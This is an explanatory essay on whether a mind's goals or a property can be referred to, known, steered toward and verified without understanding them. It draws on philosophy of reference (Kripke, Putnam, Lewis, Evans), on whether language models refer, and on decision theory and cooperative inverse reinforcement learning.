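# Whether a mind's goals can be known, and a property aimed at, without understanding them

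## Referring, knowing, steering and checking: four things one might do without understanding

People talk about and rely on many things they do not understand. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in *True Believers* (1981) that most people who use a computer have no idea what physical principles make it reliable, yet they predict its behaviour accurately from a rough notion of what it was designed to do. This lack of understanding causes little trouble with computers and alarm clocks, but it is less clear how far people can manage without understanding when they are dealing with another mind's goals, or with a good outcome that lies beyond their own concepts. Philosophers of language and mind have long worked on parts of this problem, and it is now a practical one for researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), who build systems whose inner workings they cannot follow.

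A person who doesn't understand a thing may still be able to refer to it, hold true beliefs about it, steer toward or away from it, or check whether it is present. Having one of these abilities does not guarantee having the next.

### A novice with a Geiger counter

Suppose a woman who knows no physics owns a Geiger counter, which has a display and a sealed tube of gas with a wire down the middle. Radiation that enters the tube knocks an electron off a gas atom. The wire attracts the electron, more atoms lose electrons in turn, and the resulting current moves a needle or makes a loudspeaker click. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *What is a Geiger Counter?* explains that none of the five human senses can detect radiation, so the woman depends entirely on the clicks. A technician has told her that radiation causes the clicks, that a lot of radiation is dangerous, and that some clicking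 is normal (natural background radiation typically produces five to 60 counts a minute, or more).

Reference is the relation by which a word, a thought or a formula is about a particular thing or property. When the woman says that there is radiation in the cellar, she is talking about the same thing a physicist would be, even though she could not define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) distinguishes what a belief is about from the vehicle by which it is formed. A driver who looks at the fuel gauge and concludes that the tank is half empty has formed a belief about the fuel, and the gauge is only the vehicle. In the same way, the clicks are the vehicle by which the woman forms a belief about the radiation.

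A person can refer to something and still have false beliefs about it. If the woman imagines radiation as an odourless smoke that a closed door will keep out, she is wrong about radiation, which is possible only because she has managed to refer to it. With the technician's help, she can also have true beliefs about it, for example that there is more radiation in the cellar than in the garden.

Steering means acting to bring about more or less of a property, and it requires a signal that varies with what one does. If she had left the counter at home and only read in a newspaper that there was radiation somewhere in the building, she would have known something true but had no reason to walk in one direction rather than another. With the counter, she can take a few steps, listen, and carry on if the clicks slow down or turn back if they quicken. She does not need to know why distance makes a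 difference.

Verifying that a room is safe is harder. It requires a test that would have given a different result if the room were dangerous, and a quiet Geiger counter alone does not meet this standard. The counter does not identify the type of radiation or its energy, and its sensitivity varies greatly between types. According to Loma Linda University Health, a Californian hospital system, a Geiger counter registers only about 1 to 6 percent of the decays from substances that emit low-energy beta particles (fast electrons). The Health Physics Society, a professional association for radiation safety, lists a different technique for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen.

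Geiger counters can also fail in very strong radiation. After each pulse, the tube registers nothing for a short recovery period called its dead time, so when pulses arrive too fast the counter misses some of them. Oncology Medical Physics' *Geiger Counters*, a reference page for hospital physicists, warns that a counter can read near zero inside a clinical beam. Most modern counters guard against this with an alarm or an off-scale reading, but an old one may not. This failure also affects steering. The rule "go where it clicks less" takes the woman away from a weak source, but near a strong enough source it could take her closer, and the sound of an old counter would not reveal that the rule had stopped working.

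### Knowing that something is so and understanding why

The woman lacks comprehension, or understanding, which means grasping a thing well enough to recognise it unaided, explain it and predict it in new situations. Philosophers contrast this with knowing that something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can know it is raining just by opening their eyes, while knowing very little about why it is raining or when it will stop. Dennett drew the same contrast for methods: "Having a good strategy is one thing; knowing why it works is another."

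The contrast matters for anyone who relies on experts, because testimony seems to pass on knowledge far more readily than understanding. A traveller can know that the next train arrives at 4:15 because someone told her, but a teacher who explains how type II diabetes works can't be sure that her students understand it. The philosopher Myles Burnyeat concluded from cases like this that understanding does not pass between people in the way knowledge does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two possible explanations. Linda Zagzebski argues that each person has to see the relevant connections first hand. Alison Hills holds that understanding is an ability, and that abilities in general are difficult or impossible to transmit.

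Not everyone accepts the contrast in this strong form. In Stephen Grimm's counterexample, a man arrives late for a meeting and explains, "Traffic." The listener understands at once why he is late. Arguably this is because she already knows how traffic delays people, and a listener who didn't would learn the cause and little else. Others hold that merely knowing a cause is a low degree of understanding, which testimony can transmit. On either view, how much the hearer comes to understand depends heavily on what she already knows.

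The technician, for example, can tell the woman not to trust her counter near a treatment beam, but a list of such warnings covers only the cases that somebody foresaw. If she understood dead time, she could work out for herself which other situations to avoid. In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, an essay on minds that outgrow their observers, tsvibt (2023) defines comprehension similarly, as knowing a thing well enough that some conclusions about it will hold across a very wide range of contexts in which it might later appear.

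Understanding also comes in degrees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* discusses Catherine Elgin's example of a second-grader who thinks that human beings descended from apes. This is false, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but the child has some grasp of evolution and is better off than someone who thinks that humans did not evolve at all. The woman with the counter has some grasp of radiation too. In most real cases, then, the question is how much a person can do with a little understanding, and what she understands. If she trusted her counter in a treatment beam, her mistake would come from ignorance of the counter as much as from ignorance of radiation. People also overestimate how much they understand. The psychologist Frank Keil found that they often think they know how a helicopter achieves lift, or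 how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they do not.

### Goals, world-models and ontologies

Radiation has no aims. Minds do, and describing them takes some further vocabulary.

A goal, or objective, is the outcome or criterion toward which an agent directs its choices. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early paper on purpose in machines and animals, described a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A target-seeking torpedo has a goal in this sense, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement heads toward no particular final condition.

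A world-model is an agent's internal representation of how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, even if the representation is incomplete. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define it more narrowly as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

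An ontology is the set of basic kinds of things and properties that a world-model uses to describe the world. An agent's goal may be defined in terms of the things in its ontology. De Blanc (2011) observed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that if the agent then replaces its ontology with a better one, the original goal may no longer be well defined.

A thermostat's goal is a room temperature close to the setting. It has almost no world-model, since it switches the heating on below the setting and off above it without predicting anything. Its ontology, if the word applies, contains a single quantity, and even calling that quantity temperature is generous. Dennett observed that a thermostat has no concept of heat, and that the same mechanism, with a different sensor and output, could regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train.

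A cat chasing a mouse has a world-model, though perhaps a small one. As Rosenblueth and colleagues noted, it runs toward where the mouse is going to be, so it must extrapolate the mouse's path to some extent. Its ontology must at least include things that move. A chess program's goal is to win, its world-model consists of the rules that determine which moves lead to which positions, and its ontology contains pieces, squares and turns. That ontology doesn't include the opponent's mood or the electricity supply, even if the game depends on them.

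A game-playing program's goal may be far easier to state than its mechanism. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the network that selects moves in AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas its goal can be described in one short sentence.

It is tempting to conclude that a system has a goal whenever one can describe it as having one, but this proves too much. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) considers a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. One can credit it with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and the description fits perfectly. Some further standard has to exclude such cases, and there are several proposals:

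- Dennett looks for predictive gain. A lectern behaves exactly as if it desired to stay where it is, but everyone could predict that already, so the talk of desire adds nothing.
- Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compare two descriptions of the same behaviour, one as a device that maps inputs to outputs and one as an agent that optimises something. Newton's laws predict the fall of a stone more easily than a wish to reach the ground would. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.
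- *Discovering Agents* (2022) counts as agents those systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The broken thermostat fails this test, since its output would stay the same whatever effect it had on the room.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* expresses doubt that any standard will settle the matter, because the verdict nearly always depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point.

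An observer who has settled on a standard must still find out which goal a system has. Richens and colleagues describe how goals, world-models and policies are related. A goal and a world-model together determine a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. An observer who knows the policy and the world-model can infer the goal. Their own theorem concerns recovering an agent's world-model from its policy and goals. They proved that, in finite environments the agent observes fully, any agent able to achieve a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have a world-model encoded in its policy. They also proved that the recoverable model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more competent or handles longer sequences of goals. An observer who has only behaviour to go on therefore knows neither the goal nor the world-model. If the cat runs to an empty corner, it may expect the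 mouse to appear there, or it may not be after the mouse.

### Two questions and where they meet

Can others know what a mind is after without following its thinking, and can an agent aim at a property it does not grasp? The case of the woman with the counter raises both questions in a mild form. She is trying to get away from something she cannot explain. A neighbour who watches her stop, turn and walk on, but cannot hear the clicks, may or may not work out what she is doing.

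A more serious case involves AI. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) tells the story of Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. The system is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units. Training has adjusted the connections between them to match the verdicts of human credit assessors on millions of old applications. The bank can tell Lucie that the score is about her creditworthiness. It can even show her all ten layers, with 128 units in each and about 150,000 connections, and let her watch the numbers pass through them. She still doesn't know why she got 550. Lucie can refer to what the system measures, and she may well believe the bank's account of it, but she cannot check whether the score tracks creditworthiness or something that merely correlated with it in the old applications.

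Both questions arise when people try to check that an AI system has the goal they meant it to have. Its developers first need a pointer, which is any specification (a description, a set of examples, a measuring procedure) meant to pick out a property without spelling it out. SmartCredit's pointer was the collection of old assessments. After training, the developers have to identify the goal of a system whose computations they cannot follow, then compare that goal with the property they had in mind, which they may not fully understand either. A problem at either step undermines the check, and a reassuring result is evidence only if an unwanted goal would have produced a different result.

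People disagree about how much of this is possible without understanding, and a person may accept one of the following claims and reject another. The first is that a speaker can refer to a thing without understanding its nature at all. The second is that an agent can reliably steer toward a property it does not understand if it has a suitable signal, adviser or specification to follow. The third is that an observer can know which outcome a mind is working toward without being able to follow how it will get there, and tsvibt calls such a mind "comprehendible indirectly". Opponents hold that nobody can know or direct a mind's goals without understanding the mind itself, especially when the mind keeps acquiring ideas that its observers lack.

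## The case that one can refer to what one does not understand

Most philosophers of language accept that people can refer to things whose nature they do not understand. The view behind this is externalism, which *Philosophie du langage et de l'esprit* (Recanati, 2024) calls the dominant doctrine today. Externalists hold that what a word or thought is about depends at least partly on the speaker's surroundings and her relations to the things in them. Externalism grew out of objections to Bertrand Russell's older theory, which already allowed that speakers could be ignorant of much about the things they referred to.

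### Russell's descriptions

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell distinguished two ways of knowing a thing. A person is acquainted with something if she is directly aware of it, as she is of a pain or a patch of colour in front of her. Russell thought that she is acquainted with very little, and that she knows tables and other people's minds only by description, as "the so-and-so". She knows that exactly one thing has a certain property, and this lets her have beliefs about it. For example, historians who don't know who the man in the iron mask was can still say that he died in the Bastille in 1703.

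Russell analysed "the F is G" as the claim that exactly one thing is F and that this thing is G:

∃x ( F(x) ∧ ∀y (F(y) → y = x) ∧ G(x) )

In a sentence about "the F", the property F determines which thing the sentence concerns, and the speaker may know nothing else about that thing. For example, the British philosopher Gareth Evans stipulated that "Julius" names whoever invented the zip, a case Chrisley discusses in *Singular Terms and Reference*. Anyone who hears the stipulation can say truly that Julius was an inventor, without knowing who Julius was.

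Russell did require some understanding. He held that every proposition a person can understand consists entirely of things with which she is acquainted. So if she describes something she has never met as the thing that has the property F, she must still grasp F.

### Names and causal chains

Russell thought that ordinary names are abbreviated descriptions. The American philosopher Saul Kripke attacked this idea in his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*. Many people know only that the logician Kurt Gödel proved arithmetic incomplete (roughly, that no consistent set of axioms settles every question about whole numbers). Kripke asked his audience to imagine that an unknown man named Schmidt had done the work and that Gödel had stolen the manuscript. If the description fixed the reference, these people would have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought it obvious that they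 would have been talking about Gödel and saying something false. He added that many people could say nothing about Richard Feynman except that he was a physicist. Thousands of people fit that description, but those who know nothing more about Feynman still use his name to refer to him.

In *Do Language Models Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) combine the two points. Lucy, who is taking a logic class, has never heard of Giuseppe Peano until she reads a one-sentence article stating that he proved arithmetic incomplete. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this. Lucy has no true belief that distinguishes Peano from other logicians, except trivial ones such as that people call him "Peano". But if she texts the sentence to a friend, the friend will take her to have said something false about Peano.

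Kripke proposed that reference begins with a kind of baptism, in which somebody names a person or a sample, and that the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they heard it from. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark lacks this intention, so he starts a new chain. On this account, the baptism and the chain fix the reference, so a speaker can refer to a thing without knowing any fact that would identify it, or even knowing about the chain.

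However, a name's reference can change as people pass it along a chain. Evans pointed out in 1973 that "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood the reports he heard and applied it to the island, although he meant to follow local usage. His intention and the chain both lead back to the mainland, but "Madagascar" now refers to the island. Kripke's picture therefore needs some further condition to explain how a reference can shift. Relying on a chain is also risky because a person who knows nothing else about the thing has no way to notice such a shift.

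### Elms, water and arthritis

Hilary Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech. If he had pointed to an elm and said, "This is a beech," he would have been wrong, which shows that his word "beech" still referred to beeches. Putnam explained this by the division of linguistic labour. A community needs some people who can tell the two trees apart, and the rest can use the words by deferring to them. The experts' practice helps fix the reference, so an ordinary speaker can refer to beeches without knowing any difference between them and elms. The community still requires speakers to know a minimum, which varies from word to word. Putnam thought that English speakers have to be able to tell tigers from leopards, but not elms from beeches.

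His other famous example involves no experts. Twin Earth is a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and lakes has a different chemical composition, which Putnam abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the relevant chemistry, and a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same beliefs about what they both called "water". Putnam held that her word still referred to H2O and her double's to XYZ, because the nature of the samples around them fixed the reference, even though nobody knew what that nature was. If she had travelled to Twin Earth and called the liquid there "water", she would have been mistaken, although no one alive could have corrected her.

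*Deferential Concepts* (Recanati 2000) uses a distinction from Keith Donnellan to separate two kinds of reliance on others in these examples. People who know no chemistry can still tell water from gin and olive oil, and they need a chemist only for unusual cases such as Twin Earth. Putnam needed help with elms even in an ordinary park. Recanati argues that this second kind of reliance must end somewhere. If everyone used "elm" to mean whatever tree other people call an elm, the word would never denote any particular tree. "Water" had a definite reference in 1750 because people could pick out samples, even though chemists were as ignorant as everyone else. An individual can therefore refer to a thing while knowing almost nothing about it, provided that somebody in the community can at least recognise it.

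Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to the contents of thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). In his example, a man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it is in his wrists and fingers. He comes to fear that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and inner experiences, in a community where "arthritis" also covers certain ailments outside the joints. There the man's fear would not have been about arthritis, and it might have been true.

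The two cases differ only in how other people use the word. In Burge's example, communal usage fixes what the patient's belief is about, even if he does not know the word's definition. His readiness to accept correction supports this reading, because if he had meant something of his own by "arthritis", the doctor would have had nothing to correct.

Recanati considers a more extreme patient, a woman who has no idea what arthritis is but tells her husband "I have arthritis" because her doctor said so. Donnellan suggested that she believes only that she has an ailment the doctor calls "arthritis", which is a belief partly about a word. Recanati replies that she has the same belief as the doctor but holds it in a different way. He compares this to the doctor's "you" and the patient's "I", which both refer to the patient. The patient thinks of the disease as whatever the doctor means by the word,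 and the doctor's understanding determines which disease that is.

### Defining "gene" before anyone knew about DNA

Scientists often introduce a word for something that nobody can yet recognise, so there are no experts to defer to and no samples to point at. The American philosopher David Lewis showed in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) how such a word can have a definite reference. His method has three steps:

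1. Write the whole theory as one long sentence, T(t), in which t is the new term and all the other words are ones that people already understand.
2. Replace the new term with a variable, which gives T(x), a condition that a thing may or may not satisfy.
3. Let t name the unique x such that T(x).

If the theory introduces several terms, x stands for a list of things that must satisfy the condition together. Lewis required only that the old words had a meaning before the theory was introduced, so they can describe things people cannot observe.

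The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909 and wanted it to be free of any hypothesis about what genes were made of. In a simplified theory of flower colour in peas, each plant has two genes for flower colour in its cells, one from each parent, and passes on one of the two at random. The genes come in a purple version and a white version, and they cause a plant to have white flowers only if both are white. To define "gene", one replaces the word in this theory with a variable, K, that stands for a kind of thing. Genes are then the one kind K such that each plant has two items of K in its cells, passes on one at random, and so on. The definition uses "cell", "parent", "cause" and "white", but does not mention chemistry.

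The definition is enough to make predictions. If both parents have one purple and one white gene, each passes on the white one with probability 1/2, so an offspring has white flowers with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. When Gregor Mendel bred such plants in the nineteenth century, he counted 705 with purple flowers and 224 with white, or about 24 percent white.

In the 1940s and 1950s biologists found that stretches of DNA do what the theory required of genes. On Lewis's account, they did not then have to decide whether to apply the old word to the new discovery. Genes are whatever fills the role, DNA fills the role, and it follows that genes are stretches of DNA. Johannsen had been talking about DNA without any idea of its structure. (Some viruses store their genes in RNA, a related molecule, so the identification holds for peas and people but not for everything that has genes.)

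One difficulty is that theories are rarely true in every detail. Early geneticists tended to picture genes as beads on a string, which could change places but never break in the middle. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer's experiments on viruses showed that breaks can occur within a gene. Read strictly, the old theory described nothing, so "gene" had no reference. Lewis allowed a term to name whatever comes closest to satisfying its theory, provided it comes close enough. This is sensible, but it leaves it somewhat vague how wrong a theory can be before its central term fails to refer.

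In Lewis's method, as in Russell's, a description picks out the thing a word refers to. But Lewis's description contains everything the theory implies about genes, including their causes and effects, so a mistaken belief like the one about Gödel is less likely to make the word refer to the wrong thing.

### Newman's objection

How much a description of this kind can achieve depends on its old words. The mathematician Max Newman showed this in 1928, when he objected to a theory Russell had published the year before. Russell had argued that people know only the structure of the physical world beyond their perceptions. In his view, they know that it contains things whose relations form a certain pattern, but not what the things or the relations are like.

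Newman replied that this amounts to almost no knowledge. Suppose someone knows only that there are three objects and a relation that puts them in order, as "taller than" orders three people of different heights. This is true of any three objects, such as a coin, a cat and the Moon. In logic a relation is just a set of pairs, so the set {(coin, cat), (cat, Moon), (coin, Moon)} is a relation that puts them in order. Similarly, for any structure on n items, one can match any n objects one to one with the items and count two objects as related whenever their counterparts are. So someone who knows only that some relation has this structure knows only that there are enough objects. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

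Lewis's definition of "gene" avoids this simple form of the objection because it contains words that already have meanings, such as "in" and "cause". One could pair every pea plant with two grains of sand, chosen to match the observed flower colours. The grains would have the right pattern, but the definition would exclude them because they are not in the plants' cells and do not cause the colours. If the theory's old vocabulary had covered only what a gardener can see, the definition would have excluded much less. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that in such a case, the claim that something satisfies T(x) adds little to the theory's observable consequences except a claim about how many objects there are.

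Putnam had already applied the argument to all words at once, including "cause", in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Suppose one swaps objects by some rule, so that each cat corresponds to a cherry and each mat to a tree. One can then reinterpret every name as referring to the counterpart of what it used to name, and every predicate as true of the counterparts of the things it used to be true of. Every sentence keeps its truth value. If an interpretation only has to make people's beliefs true, nothing makes "cat" refer to cats rather than cherries.

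### Natural properties

Lewis replied in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that some properties are better candidates for reference than others. Electrons resemble one another in their charge and mass. The things that are either electrons or bought on a Tuesday form a set too, but they don't resemble one another in any interesting way. Lewis called properties like being an electron natural. On his view, a word refers to whatever best combines fitting what speakers say with being reasonably natural. The relation that orders the coin, the cat and the Moon is only a list, so it is a very poor candidate.

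Putnam thought Lewis's appeal to natural properties was just more theory. If Lewis says that words refer to natural properties, a perverse interpreter can reinterpret "refer" and "natural" too, and the sentence will still come out true. Lewis answered that the world contains natural properties, and that their naturalness helps determine what words refer to whether or not anybody says so. He was not proposing to add a sentence to people's beliefs.

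If there are natural properties, the reply does rescue structural descriptions from triviality. To say that some reasonably natural relation has a given pattern is to make a substantial claim, which may well be false. Lewis could not prove that naturalness is an objective feature of the world, though, and he was content to take it as a basic notion that earns its place by the work it does. Philosophers who think that the division into natural and unnatural properties reflects human interests will not find the reply convincing. (The natural abstraction hypothesis in machine learning is an empirical relative of Lewis's view, on which different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts.)

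The reply also helps with some words much more than others. It helps with "gene" and "electron" because there is plausibly one natural kind near what the theory describes. But inflammation of the joints may be no more natural than the broader class of ailments that Burge's imaginary community calls "arthritis", and if so, only the speakers' habits can decide which of the two the word refers to. The same would be true of "fair price" or "a good life" if what people mean by them depends on a complicated mixture of human concerns. Even where one candidate is more natural, this settles what the word refers to but does not tell the speaker which candidate it is.

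### Believing a half-understood sentence

Believing a sentence that one only half understands may be different from being able to talk about genes or arthritis. In *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, the French anthropologist Dan Sperber (1997) gives an account of how people hold such beliefs. He distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which a person freely uses as premises, such as that there are leaves under the tree, from reflective beliefs, which she holds inside another belief that gives her reason to accept them.

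Young Lisa, in his example, has always taken "the Sun" to be the name of one object. Her science teacher tells the class that there are millions of suns in the universe. She can't work out exactly what a sun is, but she trusts him, so she believes that there are millions of "suns", whatever he means by that. She repeats the sentence and agrees with others who say it. She also infers from it that there are many suns, so she is not merely reciting it as she might a Latin formula. Another child learns at Sunday school that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. He knows every word, but he has only the vaguest idea of what the whole sentence could mean.

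Sperber concludes that there are concepts we "can think about … without being able to think with them". Keeping them inside a belief about their source is also prudent, because someone who used half-understood sentences as ordinary premises could run into contradictions without noticing. They may need to be kept there only temporarily. In Cognition and Culture's *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, Sperber mentions a child who hears that there are negative numbers. They don't fit her idea of a number, but she accepts on her teacher's authority that they exist, and she already knows that one writes them with a minus sign. Similarly, a student may believe a theorem because her teacher says it is true and later come to understand the proof. On Sperber's account, she still believes the same thing, but for a different reason.

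Recanati agrees that people can believe what they do not understand, but he rejects Sperber's explanation, in which a half-understood sentence has no definite meaning in the believer's mind. Recanati holds that the sentence does have a definite meaning, taken from whoever the believer defers to, so the child's attitude is ordinary belief. He proposes a mental equivalent of quotation marks, called the deferential operator. It takes a word and a competent user of it, and yields a concept whose content is whatever the word means for that user. When Lisa defers to her teacher, for example, her thought is about suns because her teacher's is.

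Andrew Woodfield objected that this describes somebody who knows she is borrowing a word, whereas most people with a shaky grasp of a word simply use it. Recanati replied that the two cases lie on a continuum. The Trinity is a harder problem for his account. Theologians who call it a mystery mean that no human being understands it, so if deference has to end with someone who does, it is hard to see which human that could be. Sperber can say that the child believes the sentence anyway, since his account requires only that the child trust the teacher.

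In the comments on his essay *Vingean Agency*, Abram Demski and a commenter discussed what a belief of this kind is good for. The commenter imagined that Alice has just invented general relativity, and that Bob, a mediocre physicist, knows she believes that time and space are relative but has no idea what that means. The commenter argued that Bob should keep making predictions with Newton's physics, even where this requires assumptions that contradict what he knows Alice believes. Demski replied that Bob also believes the sentence "time and space are relative", since he takes Alice to know better, and so he needs no separate record of her beliefs. He admitted that the probabilistic theory of belief he was using cannot distinguish "Bob thinks X is true" from "Bob thinks X is true but doesn't know what X means".

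Sperber's distinction explains how both could be right. Bob believes the sentence reflectively, on Alice's authority, and does not use it as a premise when he calculates. Another participant suggested that Bob could still use it to conclude that Newton's physics is only an approximation, and then use past experience or new experiments to bound its errors. To do this, he has to understand at least that Alice's claim conflicts with his own theory. Demski also described a case in which Bob understands even less. If Alice covers a whiteboard with mathematics so unfamiliar that Bob can't tell where one equation ends and the next begins, he has no sentence to accept and can only form beliefs about her behaviour, such as that she often writes the letter beta.

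### Evans's demand

Evans thought theories like Kripke's made thinking about things too easy. In *The Varieties of Reference*, published posthumously in 1982, he defended what he called Russell's principle: to think about a particular thing, one must know which thing it is. The Encyclopedia.com article *Evans, Gareth (1946–1980)* explains that he took this to require being able to distinguish the thing from all others. He criticised the "photograph model", on which a mental state's causes are enough to determine what it represents, just as a photograph is of whatever was in front of the camera.

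In one of Evans's examples, a man sees two identical steel balls on different days and then loses all memory of the first. Years later he remembers a shiny ball but has no idea when or where he saw it. A causal theorist would say that he is thinking of the second ball, since it caused the memory. Evans held that the man has no conception of which ball he is thinking about, and so is not thinking about a particular ball at all.

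Evans need not think that words work in the same way. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, notes that Evans agreed it is easy to acquire a name and use it to refer to its bearer. This appears to conflict with his view of thought if learning to use a name also enables a person to think about its bearer. Evans distinguished between producers of a naming practice, who know the bearer and can recognise him, and consumers, who pick up the name from them. A consumer like Lucy can say something about Peano because she takes part in the practice, whatever is going on in her mind, but Evans would question whether she also has a thought about him.

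Gersel reports in *Discriminatory Capacities, Russell's Principle, and the Importance of Losing Sight of Objects* that Evans's view has few followers and that critics have repeatedly accused him of giving no argument for it. Gersel thinks they have misread Evans, and that he did not introduce Russell's Principle to explain what fixes reference.

Even if Evans was right, his principle requires much less than understanding. A person can satisfy it by recognising the thing, by locating it while perceiving it, or by knowing a description that fits only that thing. The woman with the Geiger counter knows no physics, but she can think of radiation as whatever makes her counter click, and if that description fits only one thing, she knows which thing she means. Evans's argument concerns people who have only a name or a faded memory of the thing, and it gives no reason to think they would need a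 scientific theory of it.

### Whether a language model's words refer

Language models are a harder case, because they learn from text and may have no thoughts. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what its words mean. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* recounts their thought experiment, in which a superintelligent octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It may learn to use "coconut" exactly as they do, but it has never been on land and cannot connect the word to coconuts.

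Mandelkern and Linzen think this is too demanding. They compare Lucy with some ants at a picnic whose tracks happen to form the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing, whereas Lucy has said something false. The difference is that she belongs to a community that uses the name for Peano, even though she isn't acquainted with him and couldn't recognise him. A language model's training text also consists of words with a history of use, and that history leads back to Peano and to coconuts. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model's words probably refer as well. They leave open the important question of whether a speaker must intend, at least implicitly, to use words as the community does, and whether a model can have such an intention.

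In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Gary Ostertag replies that Kripke himself made this intention a condition for passing on a name, so anyone who relies on Kripke cannot simply drop it. His main argument is that a word's history is not enough to fix its reference, even for human beings. He says that explaining why one thing is true and not another requires citing a difference between them. The history of "water" on Earth explains why the word refers to H2O and not to XYZ, since only H2O was present. But it does not explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was also present whenever people used the word in the presence of water.

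Ostertag doubts that deference to chemists could close the gap, because chemists don't reserve the word "water" for pure samples of H2O. A chemist who asks for more warm water for a bath will accept something she would reject in an experiment sensitive to isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the same element). The public would therefore have to defer only to the right uses, and it is hard to explain how they do this without mentioning anyone's beliefs or intentions.

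His argument succeeds against the view that history alone fixes reference. Lewis's natural properties would not help either, because oxygen is at least as natural a kind as water. Presumably "water" refers to the liquid and not to oxygen because the people who first used the word were interested in the liquid and not in its ingredients, so they had some grasp of what they were naming. But it does not follow that later users need the same grasp. Lucy can borrow "Peano" from people who knew whom they meant, and a language model might borrow "water" in the same way.

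Whether a model can borrow reference depends on what borrowing requires. Koch argues that a model can inherit reference from its training data even if it has no mental states, and the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch deny that deference is essential to reference. Cappelen and Dever hold that the existing theories are modelled too closely on human speakers and need adapting before anyone applies them to AI. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if the model could have the right intentions, or if reference did not require them, but he doubts that either condition holds.

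## The case that one can steer toward what one does not understand

Someone who can refer to a thing can also aim at it. A father who has promised his daughter whatever is at the top of her birthday list has a definite goal before he reads the list. Philosophers call this a de dicto goal, one that a person holds under a description, perhaps without knowing what satisfies it. If he finds a telescope at the top of the list, he learns what he was looking for, and if she then replaces it with a drum, he will buy the drum. Another father might have the de re goal of giving her a telescope, which a change to the list would not affect.

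### Acting on a description

Decision theory explains how an agent can act on a de dicto goal. Let θ (the Greek letter theta) stand for the unknown thing described. The agent gives each possible θ a probability P(θ), and a utility function U(outcome, θ) gives the value of each outcome if that θ is the right one. The agent takes the action a with the highest expected utility, summing over every possible θ:

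EU(a) = Σ P(θ) × U(outcome of a, θ)

Gathering evidence about θ is one of the available actions. It pays if it will improve later choices by more than it costs.

Suppose one of two minerals, A or B, cures an illness, and a healer thinks it is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Giving the right mineral is worth 10 and giving the wrong one −5. If she gives A immediately, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, while for B it is only 1. If she first runs a perfect test that reduces the value by 1, she will always choose correctly, and the expected value rises to 10 − 1 = 9.

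This calculation doesn't depend on why the mineral works, which might involve chemistry that nobody will discover for centuries. The healer does need to tell the minerals apart, recognise a cured patient and know how reliable her test is. If the test is right with probability q, following it is worth 15q − 5, minus the test's cost of 1. The net value is 6 when q is 0.8, and it is higher than the value of acting immediately only when q is above 2/3. If the test gave the same answer whichever mineral worked, she would have to rely on her original guess, which is worth 3 after the cost of the test.

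Not knowing θ can also make an agent cautious. If the wrong mineral were worth −20, giving A immediately would have an expected value of −2, and she would do better to give neither until she knew more.

### A robot that learns what a human wants

In robotics, people's behaviour is often the most convenient evidence of what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, from this behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot shouldn't just adopt the reward function it infers. People's behaviour in the morning often shows that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. A person who wants coffee wants it for herself, so a robot that copied her goal would want coffee for itself. (*On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*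 raises this problem for human values in general.) The robot should instead have the fixed goal of maximising the human's reward, and gradually learn what that involves.

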